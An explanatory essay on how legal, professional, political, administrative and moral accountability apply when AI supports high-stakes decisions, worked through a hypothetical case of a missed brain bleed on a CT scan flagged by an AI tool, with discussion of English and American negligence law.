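# Legal, professional, political and moral accountability, and how they combine when AI is used in high-stakes decisions

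## What does it mean to be accountable for a decision made with AI?

Accountability is a relation between someone who acts and someone entitled to an explanation. A doctor who treats a patient, an official who stops a benefit, a judge who passes a sentence or a bank that turns down a loan may have to explain the decision to people who can question it, judge it and act on their conclusions. AI systems now help shape many such decisions. The duty to explain remains, but it is harder to tell who owes the explanation and how much of the decision was theirs. Courts, professional regulators, parliaments and injured people also want different things from the explanation, so an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy the others.

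### The CT case

A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms that suggest a stroke. The treating doctor considers giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots. It can help if a clot caused the stroke, but it can make a brain bleed much worse, so the doctor first orders a CT scan to check for one. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist knows about the flag, examines the images and reports no evidence of a bleed. The doctor gives the drug, the bleed worsens, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

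Researchers at Brown, Seton Hall and Penn State used the case of a fictional patient to study how mock jurors assign fault. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) recounts the case in detail. The researchers had to invent a case because most real malpractice claims settle out of court and out of the public record, or take years to litigate. They chose radiology because AI is further along there than in other areas of medicine, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

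Such disagreements happen in practice. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared radiologists' reports with an AI tool's output on 4,946 head scans from 2020. The report and the tool both indicated a bleed in 205 scans and disagreed on 162. A later review confirmed a bleed in 62 of the disputed scans, of which radiologists had missed 29 and the tool had missed 33.

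Many flags are also false. The tool in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) caught a bleed on a scan that the radiologist had reported as normal, but it missed 11 others and raised 46 false alarms, often because of harmless calcium deposits. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), between 19 and 26 percent of the flags from three tools in routine use were wrong. Bleeds were far more common in those samples than in the 2020 scans, where the rate was about 5 percent, and false alarms make up a larger share of the flags where bleeds are rarer. Radiologists therefore have to overrule the software fairly often, and this radiologist's mistake in overruling it doesn't settle whether they read the scan badly.

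At least six parties could have something to explain:

- The radiologist, who reported no bleed despite the flag.
- The treating doctor, who may or may not have known that the software and the radiologist disagreed.
- The hospital, which is the deployer: it put the tool into use and decided what staff should do when the tool and the radiologist disagree.
- The developer, which built the tool and knows, or ought to know, how often it is wrong.
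- The device regulator, which let the tool onto the market.
- The health minister, who answers to parliament for the regulator and, in a public health system, for the hospital as well.

### Bovens's definition

The word "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping. One history traces it to 1085, when William I of England made property holders render a count of what they possessed. Now it is mostly the authorities who answer to citizens, and the word has become a loose term of praise, close to "good governance". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens set out to define it narrowly enough that a researcher could check it against the facts. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct,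 and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens breaks accountability into seven elements, and a negligence claim against the radiologist contains all of them. The radiologist (the actor) has a relationship with the court (the forum) and is obliged to respond to it. They must explain and justify their own conduct, specifically how they examined the images and why they discounted the flag. The court can question them, then judge whether the reading was good enough, and it can impose consequences, here an order to pay compensation.

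If any one element is missing, the result is not accountability. A hospital's press statement is not made to any particular forum, so nobody can question it. A developer's engineer who tells an inquiry how such tools work in general has explained a technology but has not yet justified anything the company did. A treating doctor who chooses to tell the family what happened is acting decently but, without an obligation to explain, can also choose what to leave out.

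Bovens interprets some of the elements broadly. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can often only make recommendations and leaves parliament to apply pressure.

Scholars disagree most about the seventh element, the possibility of a sanction. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that this possibility distinguishes being held to account from giving information without commitment, even if no sanction follows. He prefers the word "consequences" because many forums approve of what they see and some reward it.

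Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, emphasise answerability, the duty to explain and justify, considered apart from any penalty. They say it requires that each side recognise the other's authority, that the forum can interrogate the actor, and that the forum's scrutiny limits the actor's power. They add that a person accountable only to themselves is not accountable at all. A hospital safety review that rules out all penalties shows how this account and Bovens's can differ. The review can produce full answers, but whether Bovens would count it as accountability depends on whether the people who give them could still face any consequences.

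### Transparency, control, liability and responsibility

Several neighbouring ideas often stand in for accountability, and each can exist without it.

Transparency makes information available. If the developer publishes its error rates, it has been transparent, but no forum has yet examined the developer. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) report in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that scholars who use Bovens's framework think transparency and explainability are necessary for accountability but don't amount to it.

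Control is power over what someone does, including power exercised in advance. A hospital exercises control when it forbids anyone to give t-PA after a flag until a second radiologist has read the scan. The rule directs conduct without requiring anyone to justify it. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, and a mainly retrospective one, although people who expect to answer for a decision often adjust it beforehand.

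Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or accept a penalty. A hospital that settles the patient's claim on confidential terms has met a liability, but it may never have explained itself publicly. A minister, by contrast, can face hours of questions in parliament without owing the patient anything.

Responsibility is the most ambiguous of the four terms. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four senses of "is responsible for" in the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The sentence "the radiologist is responsible for the brain damage" could have any of these meanings.

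| Sense | What has to be the case | In the CT case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for O | The existing bleed, the radiologist's report and the doctor's decision to give the drug all belong to the set |
| Role | A's position carries a task, a moral duty or a legal duty | Reading the scan is the radiologist's job; setting a procedure for disagreements is the hospital's |
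| Legal liability (for negligence) | A owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty | The radiologist owed the patient a duty of care; whether they breached it is the contested point |
| Moral | A caused O, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result; blame also requires that A fell short of a standard of care or respect | The radiologist had a choice and knew the danger of a missed bleed; blame depends on how carefully they looked |

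Causing an outcome is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. The treating doctor was clearly a cause of the injury but may have done nothing wrong. Porter and colleagues also limit what A can be. An AI system can be a cause and have a task, but it cannot have legal or moral duties, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone must be responsible before they can be accountable. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, describes one tradition in which responsibility comes first, and contrasts it with Helen Nissenbaum's position that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology has done. Nissenbaum's position better fits both Bovens's definition and how institutions work. The health minister took no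 part in reading the scan but still has to answer questions about it. A forum often calls people to account in order to find out who was responsible.

Lechterman also reports an argument by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that AI itself can be accountable, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. This does not meet Bovens's definition because, although deletion is a consequence, the software was never obliged to justify its conduct to anyone.

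### Many hands

A forum investigating what went wrong in the CT case will find many contributors. The developer's staff chose the training data and the threshold at which the tool raises a flag. Someone at the hospital bought the tool, someone else decided where the flag would appear on the screen, and a manager decided how many scans a radiologist should read in a shift. Each choice may look sensible alone. This is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one person's share can be established. Bovens observes that in large organisations the people who make a rule have often left before anyone sees its effects.

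AI makes the problem worse by adding an outside company, and often several, to the contributors. Novelli and colleagues point out that an opaque system has much the same effect as many hands, because it hides the causes of a bad result. They add that when responsibility is spread thinly, nobody may feel obliged to prevent harm in the first place.

Bovens lists four ways a forum can proceed anyway. It can treat the organisation as the actor and hold the hospital itself to account, which avoids having to work out who did what. It can hold the chief executive or minister to account and leave them to deal with their subordinates. It can hold any member answerable for the whole group, which is quick but usually unjust outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as medical disciplinary tribunals do. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally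 adequate. But it requires the forum to establish who did what, which is hard when many people were involved, and the forum tends to identify whoever left the clearest trace, which in the CT case is the radiologist who signed the report.

### Many eyes

The radiologist must answer to several forums that apply different criteria, a difficulty known as the problem of many eyes. A court will ask whether they showed the skill that the law requires of a competent radiologist. A professional regulator will ask whether they are safe to go on working. The patient's family may mostly want to know what happened and to hear an apology. Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social) and expects them to judge the same conduct differently, because they want different information and apply different standards.

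It follows that a hospital can be accountable to some people and not to others. Lechterman cites a study that found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a hospital could report every quarter to its funders on how the AI tool performs, yet have no procedure for telling a patient that the tool and the radiologist disagreed.

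Cooper and colleagues draw four questions from Bovens's work that make a claim of accountability precise: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Even when everyone agrees on the answers, whoever is accountable must still be able to account for the decision. A radiologist, for example, can describe how they read a scan but probably can't say why the AI software flagged it.

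### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when its effects are serious, hard to reverse, and imposed on someone with little power to refuse. The European Union's AI Act uses similar tests. Before the European Commission adds a use to one of the Act's lists of high-risk systems, it must weigh the criteria in *Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). These include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether they can realistically opt out, how much weaker their position is than the deployer's, and how easily someone could correct the outcome. The Commission may not treat an outcome that damages health as easily reversible.

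The CT case meets all of these tests. Someone with stroke symptoms in an emergency department does not choose the hospital's software and is too unwell to argue about it. A prison sentence also meets them, because nobody can give back the time served. So does denying a family a benefit it needs for rent.

The CT tool itself could come under the Act by a different route. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system is high-risk if its use appears on that list, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, as many medical devices do. After a postponement, the duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028.

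### How much of the decision the AI makes

What a person can fairly have to explain depends on how much of the decision was theirs.

In the CT case, the AI advises the radiologist. Its flag is one piece of evidence the radiologist uses to reach a conclusion, and they can explain why they accepted or rejected it.

In other cases, the AI's output takes effect unless somebody steps in. Suppose the hospital lets the tool sort the reading queue, so that scans without a flag wait longer. If the tool misses a bleed, the patient waits, even though no clinician decided that this patient should. The managers who set the default and the developer who told them it was safe have to justify the delay, while the radiologist who eventually reads the scan has little to explain.

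An AI system can also act alone. Porter and colleagues analyse an imaginary collision between a crewless ship steering itself and a ship with a crew. Nobody chose the fatal manoeuvre, so the people who designed the vessel, approved it and sent it to sea must account for it.

In practice, advice can easily become a default. People tend to go along with an automated system despite contrary evidence, both when it makes a recommendation and when it doesn't, a habit known as automation bias. They may also have a reason to do so. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the CT case, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, it will be used against them. A hospital's policy can therefore describe a tool as advisory even though staff almost never depart from its recommendations.

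This is why the AI Act considers a system's influence on decisions. Under Article 6(3), quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also fit one of four narrow descriptions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or improving the result of work a human has already completed. Having a person check the output is not among them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines, notes that high-risk systems must have human oversight to comply, and that having it does not exempt them from the category.

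## What kinds of accountability are there, and how do they differ?

The radiologist in the CT case could face a manager, a judge, a disciplinary panel and the patient's family, each with different powers and expectations. Scholars largely disagree on how to sort these relationships into types. Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of the term. The main typologies differ largely because they sort by different things, such as how tightly someone controls the actor or whom the actor answers to.

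### Sorting by control

Romzek and Dubnick's *Accountability in the Public Sector* (1987), which studies NASA after the Challenger shuttle disaster, sets out four types of accountability. The types differ by whether control over an agency comes from inside or outside it, and by whether that control is tight or loose. Imperial's *Accountability*, a set of lecture notes on public administration, describes the relationship behind each type.

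- Bureaucratic accountability comes from inside and is tight. A superior supervises a subordinate, who follows orders and standard procedures. A hospital manager relies on it when requiring radiologists to send every disputed scan to a second reader.
- Legal accountability comes from outside and is tight. An outsider makes the rules or holds a contract, and can impose formal sanctions.
- Professional accountability comes from inside and is loose. Managers defer to experts, who expect to answer for their work but want the latitude to do it well.
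- Political accountability comes from outside and is loose. Officials try to be responsive to the public or to the politician who appointed them.

An AI tool could change the type of accountability a radiologist faces. Managers who can't read scans have to trust the radiologists who can. Once the hospital has the tool, managers can count how often each radiologist overrules it and demand reasons from those who exceed a set number. Those radiologists then have to answer both as experts for how they read the scans and as subordinates for departing from the software.

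Lindberg adds the direction of the relationship to the source and strength of control, which produces twelve types. Shareholders hold executives to account upwards, superiors hold staff to account downwards, and equals hold each other to account sideways. Professional accountability is internal and sideways, and it is loose because peers can ask only about narrow parts of each other's work. Legal accountability is external, tight and usually downward.

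Scholars don't always use these labels the same way. Lindberg uses "political accountability" for politicians' rather weak control over civil servants. He calls voters' control over their representatives "representative" accountability and rates it as fairly strong. Romzek and Dubnick put responsiveness to the public under "political" and rate it as weak. Lindberg also warns against applying findings about one type to another. What makes elections work, for example, may have little bearing on peer review.

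### Sorting by forum

Bovens sorts accountability by forum, the body to which an account is given, which is more useful to someone who has to give an account and needs to know whom they will face. In his political type, voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each answers to whoever delegated to them. Parliament and ministers are therefore both actor and forum. A health minister, for example, questions officials about an AI tool and then answers parliament's questions about it.

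He considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type, because courts apply detailed standards from statutes and earlier cases. Professional bodies write codes that bind their members, and peers enforce them. Administrative accountability covers auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies), many of whom scrutinise organisations regularly, not only after a disaster. A medical device regulator fits best in this category.

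Social accountability involves answering to patients' groups, charities and the public at large. Bovens doubts that all of these relationships count as accountability, because such groups often have no power to judge or sanction anyone, and it may be unclear who belongs to them.

The type of forum doesn't always determine what the forum will examine. Bovens gives the example of an audit office, which may look at whether spending was proper or lawful, or whether the policy was efficient. An auditor could therefore approve the price a hospital paid for its AI tool and still criticise the hospital for failing to test the tool.

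### Models from health care

The physicians Linda and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a scheme for accountability in health care in 1996. *Accountability* (Weber, 2018) reports that they identified at least 11 parties that can give or demand an account, including patients, nurses, employers, lenders and courts. They also listed six things to account for: professional competence, legal and ethical conduct, financial performance, access to care, public health and benefit to the community. *Accountability as a virtue in medicine* (Peteet, Witvliet and colleagues, 2023) explains that the procedures depend on which of three models applies: professional, economic or political.

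In the professional model, doctors set the standards and hold each other to them through their own organisations. The Emanuels later argued in *Preserving Community in Health-Care* that this model seems outdated for managed care plans, the American insurers that organise and limit the care they pay for. The economic model treats medicine more like a commodity, and patients exert pressure by going elsewhere. In the political model, patients are members of a community with a say in how the service is run, for instance through an elected board.

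The economic model offers little to the patient in the CT case, who could not compare hospitals during a suspected stroke and probably did not know the AI tool existed. The developer's customer is the hospital, which can switch suppliers, but this protects patients only if the hospital checks how well the tool works.

The models can also conflict. Peteet and colleagues quote the Emanuels' warning that portraying doctors as caring professionals while forcing them to act as "economic producers" will discredit medicine. A hospital would create this conflict if it bought an AI tool to make radiologists read more scans per shift, then expected them to examine every disputed scan at length.

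### Sorting by feature and purpose

Novelli and colleagues break accountability into seven features: its context, what it covers, who must answer, to whom, by what standards, through what process and with what implications. In their example, a bank uses AI to decide on loans, and a customer who suspects that the system relies on discriminatory data can ask the bank to explain its assessment of their creditworthiness. The customer may then get the decision revised.

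They also distinguish four goals. Compliance means binding people to standards, report means recording and explaining what they did, oversight means examining and evaluating the evidence, and enforcement means deciding the consequences. The same forum can pursue different goals at different times. For example, a device regulator that checks an AI tool before sale is mostly concerned with compliance and oversight, but after an injury it will want an explanation and may impose a penalty.

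In *Accountability as a Meta-Problem*, Dubnick himself later hoped to lead the field out of what he called an "intellectual rut" of typologies. The right typology depends on what it is used for. For someone who may have to answer to several forums about one decision, the most useful comparison shows how a case begins in each forum, what someone has to prove and what the outcome could be.

### The forms side by side

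The table compares legal, professional, political and moral accountability. It also includes administrative oversight, because much of the supervision of AI tools is administrative. Countries differ, so the entries on starting proceedings, proof and harm mainly follow practice in England. The last column lists consequences from mildest to most severe.

| Form | Forum | Who can start proceedings | Standard | Procedure | Standard of proof | Must there be harm? | Consequences |
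|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Civil and criminal courts | Civil: the injured person or their representatives. Criminal: usually a public prosecutor | Statute and precedent; in negligence, the standard of care | Claim or charge, exchange of evidence, trial | Civil: more likely than not. Criminal: beyond reasonable doubt | Negligence: yes. Crime: depends on the offence | Explanation in evidence; court orders to act or stop; compensation or a fine; prison |
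| Professional | Regulators and their tribunals | Anyone can complain; the regulator can also act on its own information | The profession's code and expert opinion | Investigation, then a hearing in serious cases | More likely than not; some US states require clear and convincing evidence | No | Explanation; warning; conditions on practice; suspension; loss of licence |
| Political | Parliament, its committees and voters; informally, the media | Members of parliament; voters at an election | Open: competence, honesty, results or policy | Questions, inquiries, debates and votes | None | No | Explanation; apology; change of policy; loss of office |
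| Moral | The people affected, colleagues and the wider community | Anyone with a fair claim to an explanation, above all the person harmed | Shared expectations of care, honesty and respect | No fixed procedure | None | No | Explanation; apology; making amends; lasting loss of trust |
| Administrative oversight | Ombudsmen, auditors, inspectors and device regulators | Ombudsman: usually a complainant. Others: often the body itself | Statute, official norms and efficiency | Inspection, review of records, published report | Varies; usually less formal than in court | Ombudsman: usually some injustice or hardship. Others: no | Explanation; recommended apology; warning; conditions on a service or product; recommended payment or a fine; loss of registration or market access |

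The harm column matters most when a careless decision turns out well. If the radiologist had dismissed the flag without opening the images, but the patient had no bleed, nobody could sue for negligence because nobody was injured. A professional regulator could still act, since the same habit could hurt the next patient, and colleagues would have good reason to be angry.

Who can start proceedings matters most when the patient knows little. A family that never hears about the AI flag may see no reason to sue or complain. Inspectors and regulators who can open a case themselves don't depend on the family, but they still need somebody to record that the radiologist and the tool disagreed.

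Standards of proof depend on what is at stake. A criminal court can imprison people, so it requires near certainty, while a civil court can award compensation if the evidence favours the claim even slightly. Parliament and the family have no set standard. They can hear the other side's explanation before deciding, but no rule requires them to.

### Severe consequences and serious blame

In rising order of severity, the consequences are having to explain oneself, an apology, a warning, conditions on future work, compensation, loss of office or licence, and prison. No forum in the table can impose all of these. A tribunal can end the radiologist's career but can't order anyone to pay for the patient's care. A civil court can award millions in compensation without affecting the radiologist's licence. A family that wants money, an apology and some assurance that it won't happen again may need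 to go to several forums.

The ranking is approximate because it ignores who bears the consequences. In England, an NHS hospital normally pays compensation for an employee's negligence. A radiologist may therefore lose more from a published warning than from a large award of damages, even though the warning ranks lower.

A person can face a severe consequence without deserving serious blame. Compensation is the clearest example, because it depends on what the victim lost. If two equally tired radiologists make the same mistake, one patient may recover fully while the other needs care for life. The second patient's award will be far larger, even though the radiologists were equally careless.

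Novelli and colleagues point out that strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, makes people accountable without making them morally responsible. Under strict product liability rules, a developer could owe large damages for a defective AI tool even if its engineers had built it carefully.

Political consequences can be out of proportion too. A minister may resign over a mistake by officials they have never met. Bovens notes that punishing the head of a large organisation for its mistakes often meets moral objections, because the penalty may bear little relation to what that person did.

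Publicity can also do more damage than a verdict. Bovens cites Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose image and career were ruined by negative coverage. The criminal case against her in Belgium collapsed, and although the European Court of Justice found in 2006 that she had breached her duties, it let her keep her pension.

Someone can likewise deserve serious blame but face mild consequences or none. A radiologist who never opened the images may deserve more blame than one who studied them for ten minutes and misread them, but if the careless radiologist was lucky and nobody noticed, no forum has anything to examine.

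### Does accountability require the possibility of sanctions?

The political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strøm share Bovens's view that accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Lindberg names Catalina Smulovitz and Enrique Peruzzotti among those who disagree. Their concept of "societal accountability", which citizens' groups and the media exercise, includes no right to sanction. Lindberg objects that officials could then disclose only as much as they liked, and would in effect be holding themselves to account.

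Lindberg takes a position in between. He thinks a forum must be able to punish someone for refusing to explain a decision, but need not be able to punish them for the decision itself. An ombudsman, for example, typically can't penalise an agency for a poor decision but can go to court if the agency withholds information.

An otherwise penalty-free hospital safety review meets Lindberg's test of accountability if staff must attend and the hospital can discipline them for refusing to answer. It may also meet Bovens's test if colleagues think less of someone after hearing the answers. If attendance is voluntary and staff face no consequences for staying away, the review fails Lindberg's test and probably Bovens's, though the hospital may still learn a lot from it.

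Novelli and colleagues are more permissive. They say that leaving out one of the four goals, including enforcement, produces a surrogate for accountability but doesn't invalidate it. They also describe the opposite case, where a forum can punish people but receives no explanation from them. A confidential settlement comes close to this.

Formal powers are a poor guide to what happens in practice. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes explanation, debate and consequences as varying independently, so a forum may hear a full explanation and do nothing, or impose a heavy penalty after little discussion. Parliaments with strong powers can be ineffective if members lack the will or expertise to use them. Journalists have no formal power to sanction anyone but can end a career. Voters can remove a government but often know little about what it did and rely on journalists to tell them.

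Because the forums depend on each other, there is less reason to test each one alone. The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny's *Accountability works* calls accountability "hard" where it provides sanctions and redress, and "soft" where it relies on persuasion and advice. It recommends a web of bodies that complement each other's work. For example, a patients' group that can only ask questions may still uncover something that a court or regulator later acts on.

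Lindberg's minimum seems right for answerability, since a duty to explain is hardly a duty if the actor can ignore it without penalty. But accountability as a whole requires more. A full explanation from the hospital does not much help a patient who needs lifelong care, and a regulator that learns of a dangerous tool must be able to act.

Research on AI has paid less attention to consequences than to explanation and oversight. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies from January 2022 to March 2026 on applications of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It coded each study for five aspects of accountability: disclosure and justification, human oversight, organisational governance, moral and professional duties, and enforcement and redress. Oversight and disclosure received the most attention, and enforcement and redress the least.

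Their search method may explain part of this result. Their search terms included "accountability", "oversight", "audit" and "governance" but not "liability", "sanction" or "redress", and their five databases mostly cover science and engineering, so they would have missed much of the work in law journals on who pays when AI causes harm. They also excluded studies of earlier kinds of AI, which probably rules out most research on tools like the one in the CT case.

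Even so, other findings in the review support the same conclusion. Safeguards close to the model, such as logging its outputs, are already standard in working products, whereas researchers have tested human oversight mostly in simulations. Chaturvedi and colleagues list eight public datasets and testing resources, none of which measures how effective enforcement is. Novelli and colleagues noticed a related tendency in policy, where policymakers more often treat accountability as a general quality that AI should have than as a concrete legal mechanism.

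### Is moral accountability a true form?

The strongest reason to exclude moral accountability from the kinds of accountability is that it may have no forum. Novelli and colleagues rule out answering only to oneself because accountability without outside scrutiny would be no different from moral responsibility. Mulgan's *'Accountability'* similarly argues that the word's core meaning is being called to account for one's actions, and that scholars stretch it when they apply it to the internal side of officials' behaviour.

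Bovens (2005) allowed the forum to be a "virtual entity" such as God or one's own conscience. His 2007 article leaves conscience out of its five main types of accountability but mentions personal accountability in a footnote as a further possibility.

Conscience meets part of his definition, because people can judge themselves harshly and guilt can be a heavier consequence than a fine. But the radiologist who examines their own conscience both asks and answers the questions. They can stop when the questions become uncomfortable, and nobody else is there to notice a self-serving answer. Examining one's conscience is better described as taking moral responsibility than as accountability.

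The patient and the family are different, because they are other people with questions of their own. In politics, according to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a forum is legitimate either because it delegated power to the actor or because the actor's decisions affected it. The family never delegated anything to the software developer, for example, but the developer's choices may have affected them deeply. Claims of this kind are open to dispute, since people must show that the decision itself left them worse off, and in the CT case the patient was already bleeding before anyone read the scan.

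If the family's claim is sound, their relationship with the radiologist can have every element in Bovens's definition. The radiologist has an informal, moral obligation to explain. The family can ask questions, reach a judgement, and withhold forgiveness or tell other people what happened. Moral accountability is therefore a true form of accountability when there is somebody to answer to. Whether a person deserves blame is a separate question, since someone who did nothing wrong may still owe a family an explanation.

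But it is a weak form of accountability. The family can't make the radiologist meet them, and brain damage may prevent the patient from asking anything. Much depends on whether the radiologist is willing to answer. Peteet and colleagues describe this willingness as a virtue, distinct from being held accountable. They say it involves welcoming both responsibility to others and their criticism, and that it takes empathy, self-control and clarity about what one owes to whom.

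One example from Peteet and colleagues is a surgeon covering for an absent colleague. A patient returns to hospital in severe pain after back surgery. The badly overworked surgeon glances at the scan, says it is probably fine and discharges the patient, who can't yet walk. At another hospital, a careful review of the scan shows a compressed nerve. Peteet and colleagues blame the workload as well as the surgeon's character, and they want hospitals to change both.

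They also argue that relationships of accountability can't work unless the virtue comes first. They support this with a handful of scenarios, but courts and regulators exist partly to deal with people who don't welcome questions. The argument is more convincing for moral accountability, where an unwilling radiologist can refuse to talk to the family.

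## When is someone legally liable for an AI-supported medical decision?

Patients who sue over medical treatment usually sue for negligence. They must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage that the courts compensate. England has no special liability rules for medical AI, American courts mostly apply ordinary malpractice law to it, and very few cases about it have reached a judgment. Lawyers therefore reason from older cases about doctors, hospitals and equipment.

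On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which concluded that ordinary English contract and negligence law can deal with most harm from AI. The taskforce exists to clarify how English law applies to new technology, and has the support of the Ministry of Justice, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement doesn't bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects them to find it persuasive. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

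People who work with medical AI are less confident. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a commission set up by the UK's medical device regulator received 761 responses to a call for evidence. In every group of respondents, between 77 and 88 percent said the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. They chose to respond, so they may be more worried than most. Both sides could be right, because judges may be able to apply an old test to a new tool, but hospitals can't know the result until they do.

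### Duty of care

A duty of care is easy to establish for most of the people in the CT case. The radiologist, the treating doctor and the hospital all owed one to the patient. The software could not owe a duty because it is not a legal person.

It is less certain whether the developer is liable, because it never dealt with the patient. According to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the taskforce thinks a developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The maker of a tool for reading head scans is therefore more likely to be liable than the maker of a general-purpose model that a doctor consults. The taskforce thinks general-purpose developers will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*).

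### Breach in English law

English courts judge doctors by a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). In *Bolam*, a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after doctors gave him no relaxant drug and did not restrain him. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether these precautions were wise, and his claim failed.

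*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a child who died after a doctor failed to arrange intubation. That claim failed too, but the House of Lords made clear that a body of medical opinion protects a doctor only if that opinion has a logical basis. Judges have since used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use an available diagnostic test when there was a small chance of serious harm.

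In the CT case, showing that the radiologist was wrong is not enough. The court would hear experts on what the scan showed, whether a competent radiologist could have reported it as clear, and what a competent radiologist does after a flag. Some experts might say that radiologists can dismiss a flag without looking at the scan again. The court would probably reject that opinion under *Bolitho*, because another look takes minutes and t-PA can be disastrous for someone with a bleed. Dismissing a flag after a careful look is much easier to defend.

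Even an accurate tool can produce flags that are mostly wrong. Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of screened women have cancer, only about 9 percent of those with a positive result have it. Suppose a CT tool had the same error rates and 5 percent of scans showed a bleed. In 1,000 scans, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 86, so roughly one flag in three would be right. A radiologist who overruled a flag would usually be correct, but a one-in-three chance of a bleed is still far too high to give t-PA without checking.

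Courts also weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it would reduce. Delay is dangerous in a stroke, so a hospital can't be expected to convene a panel over every disputed scan, but it could be expected to phone a second radiologist.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a professional who doesn't understand an AI tool well enough will find it harder to show that they used reasonable care. For example, a radiologist who didn't know how often the tool was right could hardly have judged how much to rely on its flag.

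The treating doctor could normally rely on the radiologist's report. Relying on it becomes harder to defend if the doctor also saw the flag, knew the radiologist disagreed with it, and gave the drug without asking why.

Under *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors can also breach their duty by failing to tell a patient about a material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person would think significant. Berz suggests this could require a doctor to disclose that an AI tool is known to perform worse for patients like the one being treated. However, Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence* cites *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), under which doctors need not discuss alternatives they do not consider reasonable, if a responsible body of opinion agrees with them. Many patients would want to know about the flag before accepting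 t-PA, but someone having a stroke may be unable to discuss it.

### Breach in American law

American courts have traditionally measured doctors against customary practice, or what doctors in the same field ordinarily do. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, now recommends a standard of "reasonable medical care". epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025) explains that customary practice still counts but that juries may override it. Each state can decide whether, when and how far to adopt the recommendation.

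After the change, a hospital might not defeat an AI claim just by showing that most hospitals don't use a particular tool, and a radiologist might not defeat one just by showing that radiologists generally ignore its flags. Much would depend on the jury. Medical Brief reports that nearly 75 percent of mock jurors in the CT case found a breach when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag.

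### When the AI is right or wrong

The table shows how likely a clinician is to be in breach under current law if the tool has regulatory approval and the clinician used it for its intended purpose.

| AI output | Clinician | Example | Is breach likely? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | The tool flags a real bleed, the radiologist confirms it and the doctor withholds t-PA | No | Competent clinicians would do the same |
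| Right | Overrules it | The CT case | Possibly | It depends on whether a competent radiologist could have reported the scan as clear, and on how this one dealt with the flag |
| Wrong | Follows it | The tool misses a bleed, the radiologist also reports none and the doctor gives t-PA | Less likely, if relying on the tool was reasonable | Breach becomes likely if the radiologist barely looked at the images or ignored other evidence of a bleed |
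| Wrong | Overrules it | The tool raises a false alarm, the radiologist correctly reports no bleed and the doctor gives t-PA | No | The report was correct, even if the drug goes on to cause a bleed, as it sometimes does |

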